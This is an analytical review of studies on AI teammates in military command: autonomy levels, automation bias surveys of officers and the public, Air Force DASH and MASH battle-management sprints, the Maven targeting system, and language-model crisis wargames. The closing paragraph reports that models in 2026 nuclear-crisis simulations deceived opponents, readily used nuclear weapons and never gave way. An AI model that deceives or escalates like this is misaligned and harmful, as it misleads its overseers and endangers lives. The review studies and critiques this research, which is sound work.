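Designers are drawn to mission phase as a trigger for changing autonomy partly because people seem to want different levels of autonomy at different points. The main evidence comes from *Adapt and Overcome* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 103 participants ten short written scenarios about an AI teammate helping to respond to a cyber incident, then interviewed 22 of them. They concluded that teams can set the level of autonomy for each stage of work according to how predictable the tasks are and how far formal procedures cover them.

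Kargarnovin and colleagues report that participants accepted more autonomy in routine phases and less in later ones, where actions had graver consequences and the situation was more ambiguous. Participants judged descriptions of an AI, so the study measured their stated preferences. It did not measure whether a team that followed those preferences would stop an attack sooner or make fewer mistakes.

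Predictability and seriousness also do not always go together. In the cyber case, the later actions were both less predictable and more serious, so either could explain why people wanted more control. Shooting down a rocket over a base is serious but highly predictable, and there is no time for approval. A rule of "less autonomy in serious phases" would slow down that defence, while a rule based on predictability would let the gun fire without approval. An experiment that varied predictability and seriousness separately would be more useful to a commander than another survey about phases.

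Preferences can also be a poor guide to what a handover message should contain. In a 2024 experiment by Hauptman and colleagues, participants connected the cables of a simulated computer network while an AI configured the software. Each participant worked with either a low-autonomy or a high-autonomy AI, once when it explained a lot and once when it explained little. They rated the AI as more trustworthy and competent when it explained less. An operator might prefer a short handover message but need a longer one to take over safely. The experiment could not test this, because no participant's AI changed its level of autonomy.

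### Growing delegation in search and rescue

What people delegate when they have the choice can differ from the preferences they state. Kargarnovin and colleagues report that participants in simulated rescue missions tended to use the autonomous mode more as they became familiar with it, and that incentives changed how much they handed over. They cite two experiments. One, by Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, used a "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly plays the machine's part. The other, *A Study of Drone-based AI for Enhanced Human-AI Trust* (2022), put participants in a simulated hostage rescue with a drone that detected targets, and explored ways of encouraging them to use it.

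A measured increase in use of the autonomous mode does not mean that performance improved. A participant who delegates more in the fifth mission than in the first may have learned what the drone does well, or may have stopped checking it. Rewards for using the drone make the increase harder to interpret, because participants may be delegating more to earn the reward.

In an experiment by Kelly and colleagues, which Kargarnovin and colleagues also describe, people overestimated their AI teammates and assumed that an AI good at one kind of problem would be good at others. Repeated feedback only partly corrected this. For example, an operator who has watched a drone find vehicles in open desert might let it search a crowded town, where it does much worse. To tell whether operators are learning or becoming complacent, researchers would have to check whether they delegate more only on the tasks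 where the machine is reliable.

### Recent work on delegating to AI

In a 2025 experiment by Islam and colleagues, the AI kept control of execution while people intervened briefly to make targeted corrections. This improved the AI's learning and took people less effort than controlling everything by hand. Kargarnovin and colleagues, who class the experiment as a military study, regard it as support for a middle level of oversight, which they think can outperform either people or AI alone.

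Under this arrangement, the AI resumes after a person changes one action, so no one has to remember to restore the earlier setting. But the person must notice the mistake in time, which is the usual weakness of a veto. The corrections also helped to train the AI, so the benefit came partly from a better AI and not only from better teamwork during the mission.

An AI can also delegate to a person. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) studied an AI that passed some cases to people and kept the rest. Performance and satisfaction both improved, partly because people became more confident in their own ability. This is encouraging for triggers based on what the person and the AI each do well, although the task was civilian and no one was attacking the system.

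*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* introduces STAR-SKY, a testbed for studying how to adjust autonomy levels during air operations, which may give air forces more direct evidence. There still seem to be few, if any, public experiments that measure what happens when trained military staff raise and lower a current AI agent's authority during a mission.

### Surprise against extra work

The 2009 experiment shows that the help is useful, but it does not show that the system should decide when to give it. The usual argument for adaptive autonomy, in which the system does decide, is that it helps people when they are too busy to ask for help.

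The main objection is that a system that changes its own role can surprise the person who depends on it. An analyst who thinks the setting is still consent may leave a doubtful label alone, expecting it to wait for approval, when under veto it has already taken effect. Parasuraman and colleagues announced the change by voice and text but did not test what happens when an operator misses the announcement. Kargarnovin and colleagues review indirect evidence from experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which an update that made an AI more accurate could still make the team perform worse if it disrupted what users had learned about when the AI fails. A change of autonomy level could plausibly do similar damage, though a good announcement should reduce it.

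Adaptable autonomy avoids that kind of surprise, but critics object that it adds work when time is shortest. How serious this is depends on the task. If a reviewer takes half a minute to change the setting while 300 labels an hour arrive, only two or three more join the queue. Noticing that a change is needed is harder than making it, and a prompt from the software could help. An operator with four seconds to respond to a rocket has no time to choose a level, so someone has to choose it beforehand.

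This suggests that the operator and the system should share control over switching. Within the commander's limits, the operator could lower the level of autonomy at any time, and the system could change it on its own only when seconds matter. Letting the system lower its own autonomy freely isn't always safe, because every reduction gives the operator more to do. None of these experiments compared such a mixture with purely adaptive or purely adaptable control.

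### Handover after a machine failure

None of the experiments on changing levels described here clearly tested a handover after a failure, which is probably the kind that matters most. The 2009 experiment has no reported software failures. Participants in *Adapt and Overcome* gave opinions about scenarios, and the rescue results concern how much people delegated.

Lematta (2019) came closer, with a study in which a human navigator and a human photographer flew simulated reconnaissance missions with a software pilot. Over ten missions, the researchers introduced failures of the automation and of the pilot's autonomy, and examined how the team explored new ways of interacting when these failures occurred. The study did not compare planned ways to transfer control, so it does not show which works best.

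The best available guide is therefore the pooled evidence on fixed levels of autonomy, where people were worse at taking over after working with more automation. Adaptive autonomy might reduce that harm by giving operators regular practice, and *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites studies in which it helped maintain skills. But frequent switching could leave operators unsure what they are responsible for when the automation fails.

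An experiment could settle much of this by having trained crews work under each arrangement for several hours and then making the software fail. Researchers would measure how long the crews took to notice the failure and to act correctly, and how many errors got through in between. In some of the failures, the software should give no warning and label decoys as launchers with high confidence. A trigger based on the software's confidence would miss these failures, and a trigger based on workload might too, because an analyst who sees only high-confidence labels has a light workload.

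## What officers and the public say and choose in surveys and interviews

Senior officers seldom have days to spend in a laboratory, but some will answer a ten-minute survey. An ordinary poll that asks whether they trust AI is hard to interpret, because one officer may be thinking of a spelling checker and another of a missile. A survey experiment describes a specific system for them to judge. For example, half of the respondents might read about targeting software that waits for an officer's approval, while the other half read about the same software without that step. Researchers assign the versions at random, so the two groups should be alike on average, and any clear difference in their answers is due to the approval step. Some survey experiments also include a task, which lets researchers see what people choose as well as what they say.

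### An aircraft task in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave about 9,000 adults the aircraft task that the West Point cadets did three years later. Roughly 1,000 came from each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

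As at West Point, each person identified ten aircraft, and in most rounds they could change their answer after getting advice from an AI or a human analyst. People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice.

People were more easily swayed than that figure suggests, because the adviser contradicted their first answer in only about half of the rounds. The advice was right at random about half the time, so the rate of disagreement didn't depend on the person's skill. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed, they switched in about 46 percent of disagreements.

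The description of the adviser had a small effect. People switched about 1.7 percentage points more often when they read that an AI had been extensively tested. They followed the human most when advisers were described as tested, but followed the AI more than the human when advisers were still in testing. Skill had a larger effect, as people who got every practice round right switched in 18 percent of rounds with AI advice, while those who got none right switched in more than 25 percent.

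Horowitz and Kahn focused on experience with AI. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it better. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. The researchers scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, based on familiarity with AI, experience of using it and a short quiz. In their statistical model, the predicted rate of switching was 20 percent at the lowest score, rose to a peak of 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent at the highest score.

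The fall after the peak is less certain than the rise before it. If B is the background score, the model changes the log-odds of switching by:

1.289·B − 1.547·B²

With a starting value of 20 percent, the formula gives 16 percent only when B is 1. The highest score in the sample was 0.86, which gives about 19 percent, close to the figure for complete beginners.

It is also unclear where the peak lies, which matters to any force that wants to use the curve to plan training. The formula peaks at a score of 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, and three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. If the formula is right, a little more AI education would make most people follow advice more often. But in the raw averages, switching peaked near the average score of about 0.22, so the same education would make many people follow advice less often.

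### Why switching is a poor measure of bias

Someone who switches from a right answer to a wrong one gets the same switching score as someone who corrects a mistake. The curve therefore shows how reliance varies with AI background, but not whether people with more background make better use of advice.

An appendix to the paper more directly supports the idea that knowing more about AI helps people use it, at least when they are weak at the task itself. Among people who did badly during practice, about half of the switches made by those with the least AI background were corrections, roughly what someone who was guessing would achieve by switching blindly. The share rose to nearly 70 percent among those with the most background.

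Kahn and colleagues later separated the two kinds of switch, so they could report how often cadets and the public followed wrong advice. Neither version of the experiment can detect the other form of automation bias, in which a person misses something because the software did not flag it. Respondents always gave their own answer first, and in the rounds without advice they could not change it.

### What civilians can stand in for

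Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, who had no obvious reason to do it differently from anyone else. The West Point results count against this, because cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as comparable civilians from the nine-country sample. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* also reports that military and civilian participants responded differently when a software agent tried to repair trust after an error.

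A large public sample is still useful for finding out whether a feature influences people at all, because random assignment works as well with civilians as with soldiers. It is a poor way to estimate a trained crew's error rate, and even the size of an effect may differ between civilians and soldiers. Being told that the adviser had been extensively tested influenced the cadets but hardly affected the matched civilians, who switched in 11.7 percent of trials with a tested adviser and 11.4 percent with one still in testing.

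The cadets' results are also hard to reconcile with the experience curve. Their average background score was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the matched civilians. According to the 2023 formula, people with a score of 0.41 should switch at close to the highest rate, yet the cadets switched much less than the civilians. The comparison is rough because Kahn and colleagues gave the quiz more weight in the score. They interpret the higher scores to mean that the cadets are further along the curve, towards good judgement, which fits the raw averages better than the formula does. But in their regression, AI background was not significantly related to following wrong advice.

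Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training to reduce automation bias could be effective for military personnel. That seems plausible, but the study does not show what the training should contain. Lessons about AI, practice at recognising aircraft and military discipline could each explain the cadets' advantage. To find out, a force would have to give each one to a different, randomly assigned group.

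### War college officers rating invented systems

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers more senior than cadets. They were attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, and most were aged 36 to 55. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, nearly 100 officers gave usable responses, producing more than 800 ratings. They were a convenience sample and do not represent the US military as a whole.

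Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a description at once and estimates the average effect of each. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army had adopted in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The descriptions differed in nine ways, including the system's purpose, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

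| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths, instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision, instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy, instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| International regulation, instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection, instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission, instead of medium | +0.05 |

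All six effects are statistically significant. Officers showed no clear preference about whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or about which other countries had adopted it.

Officers preferred some human control, but full autonomy lowered their ratings by only about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Civilian deaths had an effect more than three times as large, partly because the number of deaths varied so widely across the descriptions. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human involvement did not always increase their trust.

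Their comments were often stricter than their ratings. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Yet the officers gave fully autonomous systems an average rating of 0.59, above the neutral midpoint of 0.5. The combination of full autonomy and strikes reduced trust by 0.12.

Some of Lushenko's weaker results could be due to chance. The effect for systems that protect troops, for example, is statistically significant only at the 10% level. With more than twenty comparisons, about two would reach that level by chance even if no feature mattered.

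The larger problem is that Lushenko presents the experiment as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the officers read about a technology that army forces use in battle. The experiment also did not vary the level of command. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar considerations at every level, and invites researchers who disagree to test this.

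Before they rated the system, the officers also learned how many people had died. A commander, however, has to decide whether to rely on a recommendation before knowing the result. The figure of −0.31 therefore describes how officers judge a system once they know the death toll, which may be quite different from how readily they would approve its next recommendation.

### Rank, age and nationality

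Lushenko found only limited differences between ranks. This is weak evidence that rank doesn't matter, because war college students are fairly similar in rank and only about 100 took part. Age made little difference in the nine-country experiment, where a forty-year gap changed the switching rate by less than two percentage points.

Generations of officers may differ more in what they support than in what they trust. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with Lushenko, the philosopher Robert Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says that senior officers have learned to support systems they do not trust, because military leaders present AI as necessary for staying ahead of an adversary. Lushenko also says that cadets can be trained to trust "minotaur" warfare, in which an AI directs human fighters, about as much as they trust AI for strategic decisions.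 Sparrow warns against deferring to the young on this, since people who grow up with a technology may be less critical of it than they should be.

If Lushenko is right about senior officers, a force might wrongly conclude from low ratings on a trust questionnaire that its officers would resist a system, when they would use it because their superiors expected them to.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. Lushenko cites research in which senior British officers drew on largely the same considerations as the Americans. Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students at the Finnish National Defence University for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. These studies measure attitudes, so researchers cannot directly compare the British, Finnish or American officers with the cadets and civilians who did the aircraft task.

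### What users say about checking and responsibility

There seem to be few public interview studies with analysts or operators who use deployed AI targeting software. The 22 interviews in *Adapt and Overcome* followed up a survey about an imagined AI teammate. Much of what officers have publicly told researchers comes from open-ended survey questions like Lushenko's.

Responsibility comes up repeatedly in those comments. One officer wanted a strike system to be more than 95 percent accurate if no person could be held accountable for it. Another thought AI should never have the final say on whether to go ahead. Several weighed civilian deaths against soldiers saved.

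Answers like the officer's 95 percent threshold need to be tied to a workload. At 300 identifications an hour, software that is 95 percent accurate still makes 15 mistakes an hour. Someone has to find them, and the officer's condition doesn't specify who would do it or how long they would have. To find out how this works in practice, interviewers could ask working analysts when they last rejected a label, what evidence they looked at, and what happened to the queue meanwhile.

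Even good interviews would miss some errors, because analysts can describe shortcuts they take knowingly but can't report a wrong label they accepted without noticing. To find these errors, interviewers would need to compare the answers with system logs or with errors planted in advance.

### From stated trust to behaviour

The West Point study is an unusually direct test of whether trust questionnaires predict behaviour, because the same people answered the questions and did the task. Cadets and matched civilians reported similar trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gap of about a seventh of a standard deviation. The civilians nevertheless followed wrong advice about twice as often. Within the combined sample, trust had no significant relationship with following wrong advice, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

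Groups with similar overall scores also held different opinions. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement, the percentage who agree with a statement minus the percentage who disagree. Net agreement that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans was +26.6 among civilians and −6.9 among cadets, yet cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits. A cadet who expects AI to be useful but fallible has good reason both to use it and to check it, and an average of the two opinions would not show this.

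The 2023 results on trust are harder to interpret. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with more positive attitudes to AI were more likely to follow it. But in all four of their detailed regressions on AI advice, people with higher attitude scores switched less. This contradicts their conclusion unless a high score means a negative attitude. Only one of the four results passes the usual significance threshold.

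Other experiments are consistent with the West Point study. In the four-drone simulation, Rebensky and colleagues found that accuracy and workload changed with the level of autonomy, but trust ratings did not change significantly. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found no reliable relationship between trust and overall accuracy, and people who trusted the AI adviser more tended to use its advice less appropriately. Different measures of trust, such as questionnaires, eye movements and actual use, also agree poorly with one another, according to research cited in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*.

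Researchers use "trust" to mean different things. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats it as an attitude. Lushenko defines it as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the officers in that study gave a rating and never had to decide whether to use anything, so their responses are closer to an attitude.

Pressure could widen the gap between ratings and behaviour. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Bode, drawing on earlier research, expects automation bias to increase under the stress of war. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, time pressure made people use advice less appropriately, but the pathology experiment described earlier found no increase in automation bias. When payment depended on performance, however, people spent 40 percent longer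 on their first decision and 10 percent longer considering the advice. Combat combines high stakes with short deadlines, so an officer may want to check advice more carefully but have less time to do it.

Researchers can measure behaviour more directly by recording whether people check a system's output. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, participants could accept the system's report of troops or review it. If they reviewed it, they saw three pieces of satellite data and how confident the system was. An armed force could record the same choice in its own ranking software, then compare each analyst's trust rating with the share of labels they opened and the share of planted errors they caught.

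## Military exercises and wargames with AI planning tools

Exercises come closer to real command work than surveys or student experiments, because trained staff use working software on problems like those they would face in a war. The most prominent recent series is the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At each two-week event in Las Vegas, programmers write AI tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The tools make proposals for a person to decide on, so DASH tests decision support and does not compare levels of autonomy.

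### One decision at a time

The Air Force built the series around a 2022 model that divides command into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025), each decision feeds into the next. In the launcher example, a battle manager would first decide whether the vehicle should become a target, then which weapon to use, a step called "match effectors" in the model. The manager would then choose a course of action, which adds whatever else the attack needs, such as a tanker aircraft, jamming and a route. The three DASH events of 2025 covered these decisions in order.

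DASH 1 took place in April 2025. According to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*, battle managers worked through a combat scenario without AI, then faced similar scenarios with the new tools. Their average decision time fell by a factor of seven. This figure measures people and AI working together, so it is more useful than most of the figures from later events. But the crews worked without the tools first, so the gain includes whatever they learned from that run. Practice alone is unlikely to make a crew seven times faster, though it could explain part of the difference. Normally, half the crews would start with the tools, but in DASH 1 the programmers were still writing them.

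Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme at the time, also said that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". If that means the error rate was the same, the number of invalid solutions also tripled. A crew that used to produce 15 valid and 5 invalid solutions would now have 45 valid and 15 invalid ones to sort through.

### Six thousand options in an hour

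For DASH 2, in July 2025, six companies and a team of military programmers built tools that ranked the available weapons for each target. The weapons included aircraft, Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyberattacks. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that this work is slow because someone has to find everything a strike needs. A single strike might need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link.

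In an Air Force experiment, AI tools answered in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reading one tool's solutions at 30 seconds each would take about 50 hours, but the tools also ranked their recommendations, so a crew would probably look only at the top few. The quality of those few matters much more than the total number, but the Air Force does not appear to have published data on it.

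Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the programme, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the general said that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds while staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the general's example of a bad match, an infrared-guided weapon proposed for cloudy weather. Breaking Defense points out that catching a subtle error like this takes more expertise than catching an absurd one.

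The published speed figures do not agree. Breaking Defense divided plans by time and concluded that the AI was 400 times faster. The general's times, 16 minutes for the crew and eight seconds for the AI, differ by a factor of 120. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the programme from Cannon, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. The option counts are also inconsistent. At three plans every 16 minutes, a crew would produce about 11 an hour, and 6,000 is more than 500 times that. The figures probably come from different runs, or some count single weapon matches and others count whole plans. None of them should serve as a general measure of how much AI speeds up planning.

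Ohlund said that the software's error rates were similar to people's, and that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid. A single fix to that company's algorithm would have raised the share to more than 90 percent, so one fault caused at least two thirds of the tool's errors.

Errors with a shared cause tend to occur together. If a tool does not account for cloud, it may recommend infrared weapons for every target under cloud, and its top ten options could all be wrong for the same reason. A long list of options then gives the crew little protection against the error. But a crew that spots the fault once knows where to look for it again.

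Some crews may lack the knowledge to spot a wrong recommendation from the software. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop about automatically thinking of a reconnaissance aircraft for a job that a satellite might do at less risk. Software that suggests the satellite is useful there. But Mucheberger also admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems, and someone who does not know what a destroyer's missiles can do will struggle to notice when the software recommends them wrongly.

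### The 97 percent and the 48 percent

DASH 3, in September 2025, moved on to whole courses of action. Six industry teams and one military team built the tools, and American, Canadian and British operators tried them. The official account is by Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, a press officer for an Air Force command and control wing. It contains the most striking numbers in the series:

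| Measure | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Plans judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tools only) |

The second row compares the best tools with the typical human result. The average tool may have done much worse than 97 percent, and the best crew may have done much better than 48 percent.

Choosing the winner afterwards also rewards luck. Suppose all seven teams' tools were equally good, with 80 percent of their plans viable, and judges scored 30 plans from each. The top score would still average about 89 percent, because one of the seven would usually have a lucky run. To avoid this, the organisers could pick the best tool using one set of scenarios and report its score on a new set.

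Henley gives no sample sizes or scoring rules, so readers can't tell who judged the plans, what made a plan viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. These details matter because 48 percent is a surprisingly low score for trained staff. The task may be that hard, or the scoring may have suited the software. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, that the companies attended several sessions on the Air Force's decision model and the outputs the organisers expected. If judges scored plans against those expectations and the operators had no similar preparation, part of the gap reflects how well each side knew the scoring criteria. The operators also ranged from junior to senior, so experienced operators could have done far better than the average.

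The known errors in DASH 2 involved weather, which the DASH 3 simulation could not fully represent, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures manually. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the programmers had fixed such errors. However, Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output, during the event.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point. This is consistent with a 97 percent viability score, since a workable plan can still need improvement. The "under one minute" figure covers only the software's part of the work, not the time people spent on the rest.

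### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger event, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), which joined tools for all three decisions into one sequence. Each simulation used tools from three teams, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. Captain Adam Sochia said that a job had taken the captain's team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that the team could now finish five or six in the same time (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

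That is about ten minutes per job, based on one officer's estimate, and the team had had an extra week of practice by then. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund calling the data analysis "ongoing", and no accuracy figures from MASH appear to be public.

Accuracy matters more when tools feed into each other. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all three are right in only about 73 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A commander who checks only the final plan might approve a well-prepared attack on a wrongly selected target.

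Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a mixed crew under a Space Force officer. This time the organisers apparently measured what was needed. In Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), Henley says that laboratory software assessed the crews' runs with and without the companies' tools and showed everyone the results immediately. The article also shows researchers analysing data on the operators' workload, but it gives no numbers for either the runs or the workload. The only public accounts of any DASH event seem to be press releases and interviews.

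### The missing human-with-AI condition

To judge a human-AI team, researchers need to score people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI on comparable problems. The public results contain few scores for people using the AI.

| Event | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline | Errors similar to people's | Decisions 7 times faster; accuracy not published |
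| DASH 2 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds; errors similar to people's | Not published |
| DASH 3 | 19 minutes; 48% viable | Under 1 minute; 97% viable (best tools) | Not published |
| MASH | 50–60 minutes a job | Not published | 5–6 jobs in the same time (one officer's estimate); accuracy not published |

The missing information is odd because the comparison was part of the design. According to the U.S. Department of War, the final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared people working alone with people using the machines on speed, quantity and quality.

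The missing scores can't be calculated from the other two columns. Suppose the best DASH 3 tool proposes a viable plan for 97 of 100 problems. A battle manager who reviews the plans could repair up to three bad ones but could also spoil any of the 97 good ones. If the manager repairs two and spoils ten, 89 viable plans remain. That is far more than the 48 that people managed alone but fewer than the tool's 97, so the pair shows augmentation without synergy.

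If the tool were right only 70 times in 100, the same manager might repair 15 of its 30 errors and again spoil ten good plans. That would leave 75 good plans, five more than the tool produced alone. The DASH accounts do not report how many plans people repaired or spoiled.

The two published speed gains for people working with AI are about five- to seven-fold, whereas claims for software alone range from 16-fold to 400-fold. Most of the difference is presumably the time people take to read, check and choose between the options. If a tool takes one minute to write a plan and a person takes nine to review it, even an instant tool would save only a tenth of the total time. Any large further gain would have to come from faster human review, which might come from better displays or from less checking.

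Ohlund's description of the future suggests that people will do less to prepare decisions. In the interview with SIGNAL Media, the colonel said a person "in the loop" helps to create the decision. A person "on the loop" receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted and prioritised, and then makes "some final decisions". Most writers would call both arrangements "in the loop", because nothing happens without approval. The difference is important because, as Onnasch and colleagues' pooled laboratory results suggest, people are less prepared for failures when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action.

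*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) presents a language-model assistant that runs on a laptop without an internet connection and finds passages in military manuals. Four Brazilian Air Force image analysts answered ten multiple-choice questions on radio waves and antennas, with the manual open. They scored 8 out of 10 and took 26.5 minutes on average. The assistant also scored 8, in 7.1 minutes.

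Dantas and colleagues state that no analyst has used the assistant yet, and they plan to compare the same analysts' work with and without it. The equal scores do not predict the result of that comparison, which depends partly on whether the analysts and the assistant miss the same questions. A ten-question test also measures accuracy very roughly, since a score of 8 is compatible with a true rate from about 44 to 97 percent.

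### Twenty people and two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop the Maven Smart System, targeting software that US forces have since used in combat. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now takes place three times a year, according to the U.S. Department of War. Troops practise the whole targeting process, starting with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets. Maven highlights possible targets in satellite and other images, then passes strike requests up the chain of command for approval.

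The exercises are the source of a famous claim about productivity. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Probasco (2024) wrote that the corps had matched the performance of the US targeting cell for urgent targets in the Iraq War with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the wartime cell. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes the passage and calls it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. Because CSIS takes the figure from Probasco, the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

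Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Many of the interviewees had helped build the system or had used it, so they knew it well but also had reasons to think highly of it. The report does not attribute the comparison to any interviewee or document.

The claim also leaves "performance" undefined. The corps might have matched the wartime cell on targets per hour, time from detection to firing, or accuracy, which are very different achievements. The wartime cell faced an enemy who hid among civilians, whereas the corps ended its exercises by firing at practice targets. Satellites and networks had also improved since the Iraq War, which would have saved labour even without AI.

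The two headcounts also may not cover the same jobs. Probasco describes 20 people "in" the corps's cell but more than 2,000 whom the wartime cell "benefitted from", a phrase that could include supporting staff elsewhere. At least 21 companies worked on the corps's software, and their employees do not seem to be counted among the 20. The true reduction in staff is therefore probably smaller than a hundred to one. Even if the comparison overstates it tenfold, one person would still be doing the work of ten.

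Army leaders hope to have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Twenty people working without a break could spend a combined 72 seconds on each decision. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all had to consider each one, they would have 24 seconds apiece. Exercise organisers could plant errors to test whether people still catch them at that pace, but the published accounts describe no such test.

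### Strengths and limits of exercises

Exercises are good for finding faults that a laboratory would miss. During Maven's development, soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed, and worked with the programmers to improve it. The corps did this in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise. In DASH 2, battle managers found that some tools failed to recognise a particular message. From this the Air Force also learned that it needed to organise its data better. Experienced staff can notice such problems without being told what to look for, and they know which ones would matter in a real operation.

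Exercises such as DASH and MASH are poor at measuring how well the finished tools work, because the operators who judged the software had also helped to design it, with programmers sitting beside or behind them. Software that programmers adjust all week to fit one scenario will usually do better in that scenario than in an unfamiliar one. At MASH, the quantity and quality of plans rose noticeably in the second week, but by then the crews had practised and knew the problems better, so the gain can't be credited to improvements in the tools alone.

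No exercise described here included an opponent who was trying to fool the AI and could learn from the AI's mistakes. The DASH scenarios became more demanding, however. Ohlund told Henley that the July 2026 event drew on game theory and gave crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Exercises, like laboratory tasks, also lack the pressure that real commanders face because they must answer for the people they kill.

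Better scoring would cost little compared with the events themselves. The organisers could keep one scenario secret until the last day and let half of the crews use AI first. Judges who had not worked on the tools could then score all the plans without knowing which were made with AI. The results would also need to reach other units. CSIS cites a 2025 Government Accountability Office report that found "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned" in the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its forces.

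### Language models in crisis wargames

Players in a wargame usually make larger choices than participants in DASH, such as whether to fire on another country's ships. Interest in using AI for wargames is growing. A senior Air Force official said on 30 November 2026 that AI would transform military wargames in the coming years, according to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026).

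The best-known comparison of language models with human experts dates from 2024 and is now old. Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and asked models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation to respond as such teams would. The responses broadly agreed, but the models' could be more aggressive and differed on particular actions. When the models wrote out a discussion between imaginary players, the players agreed with each other far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices.

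This is a serious weakness for using a model in place of human players, because a wargame is supposed to show how different people would react. It is less informative about the quality of the models' advice, because a crisis has no known right answer and either the model or the experts may be wrong when they disagree.

In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what their opponents believed, which suggests more skill than the 2024 models showed. They also readily resorted to nuclear weapons, and none chose to give way. The games had no human players, so they can't show whether experts would have been more restrained in the same crises.

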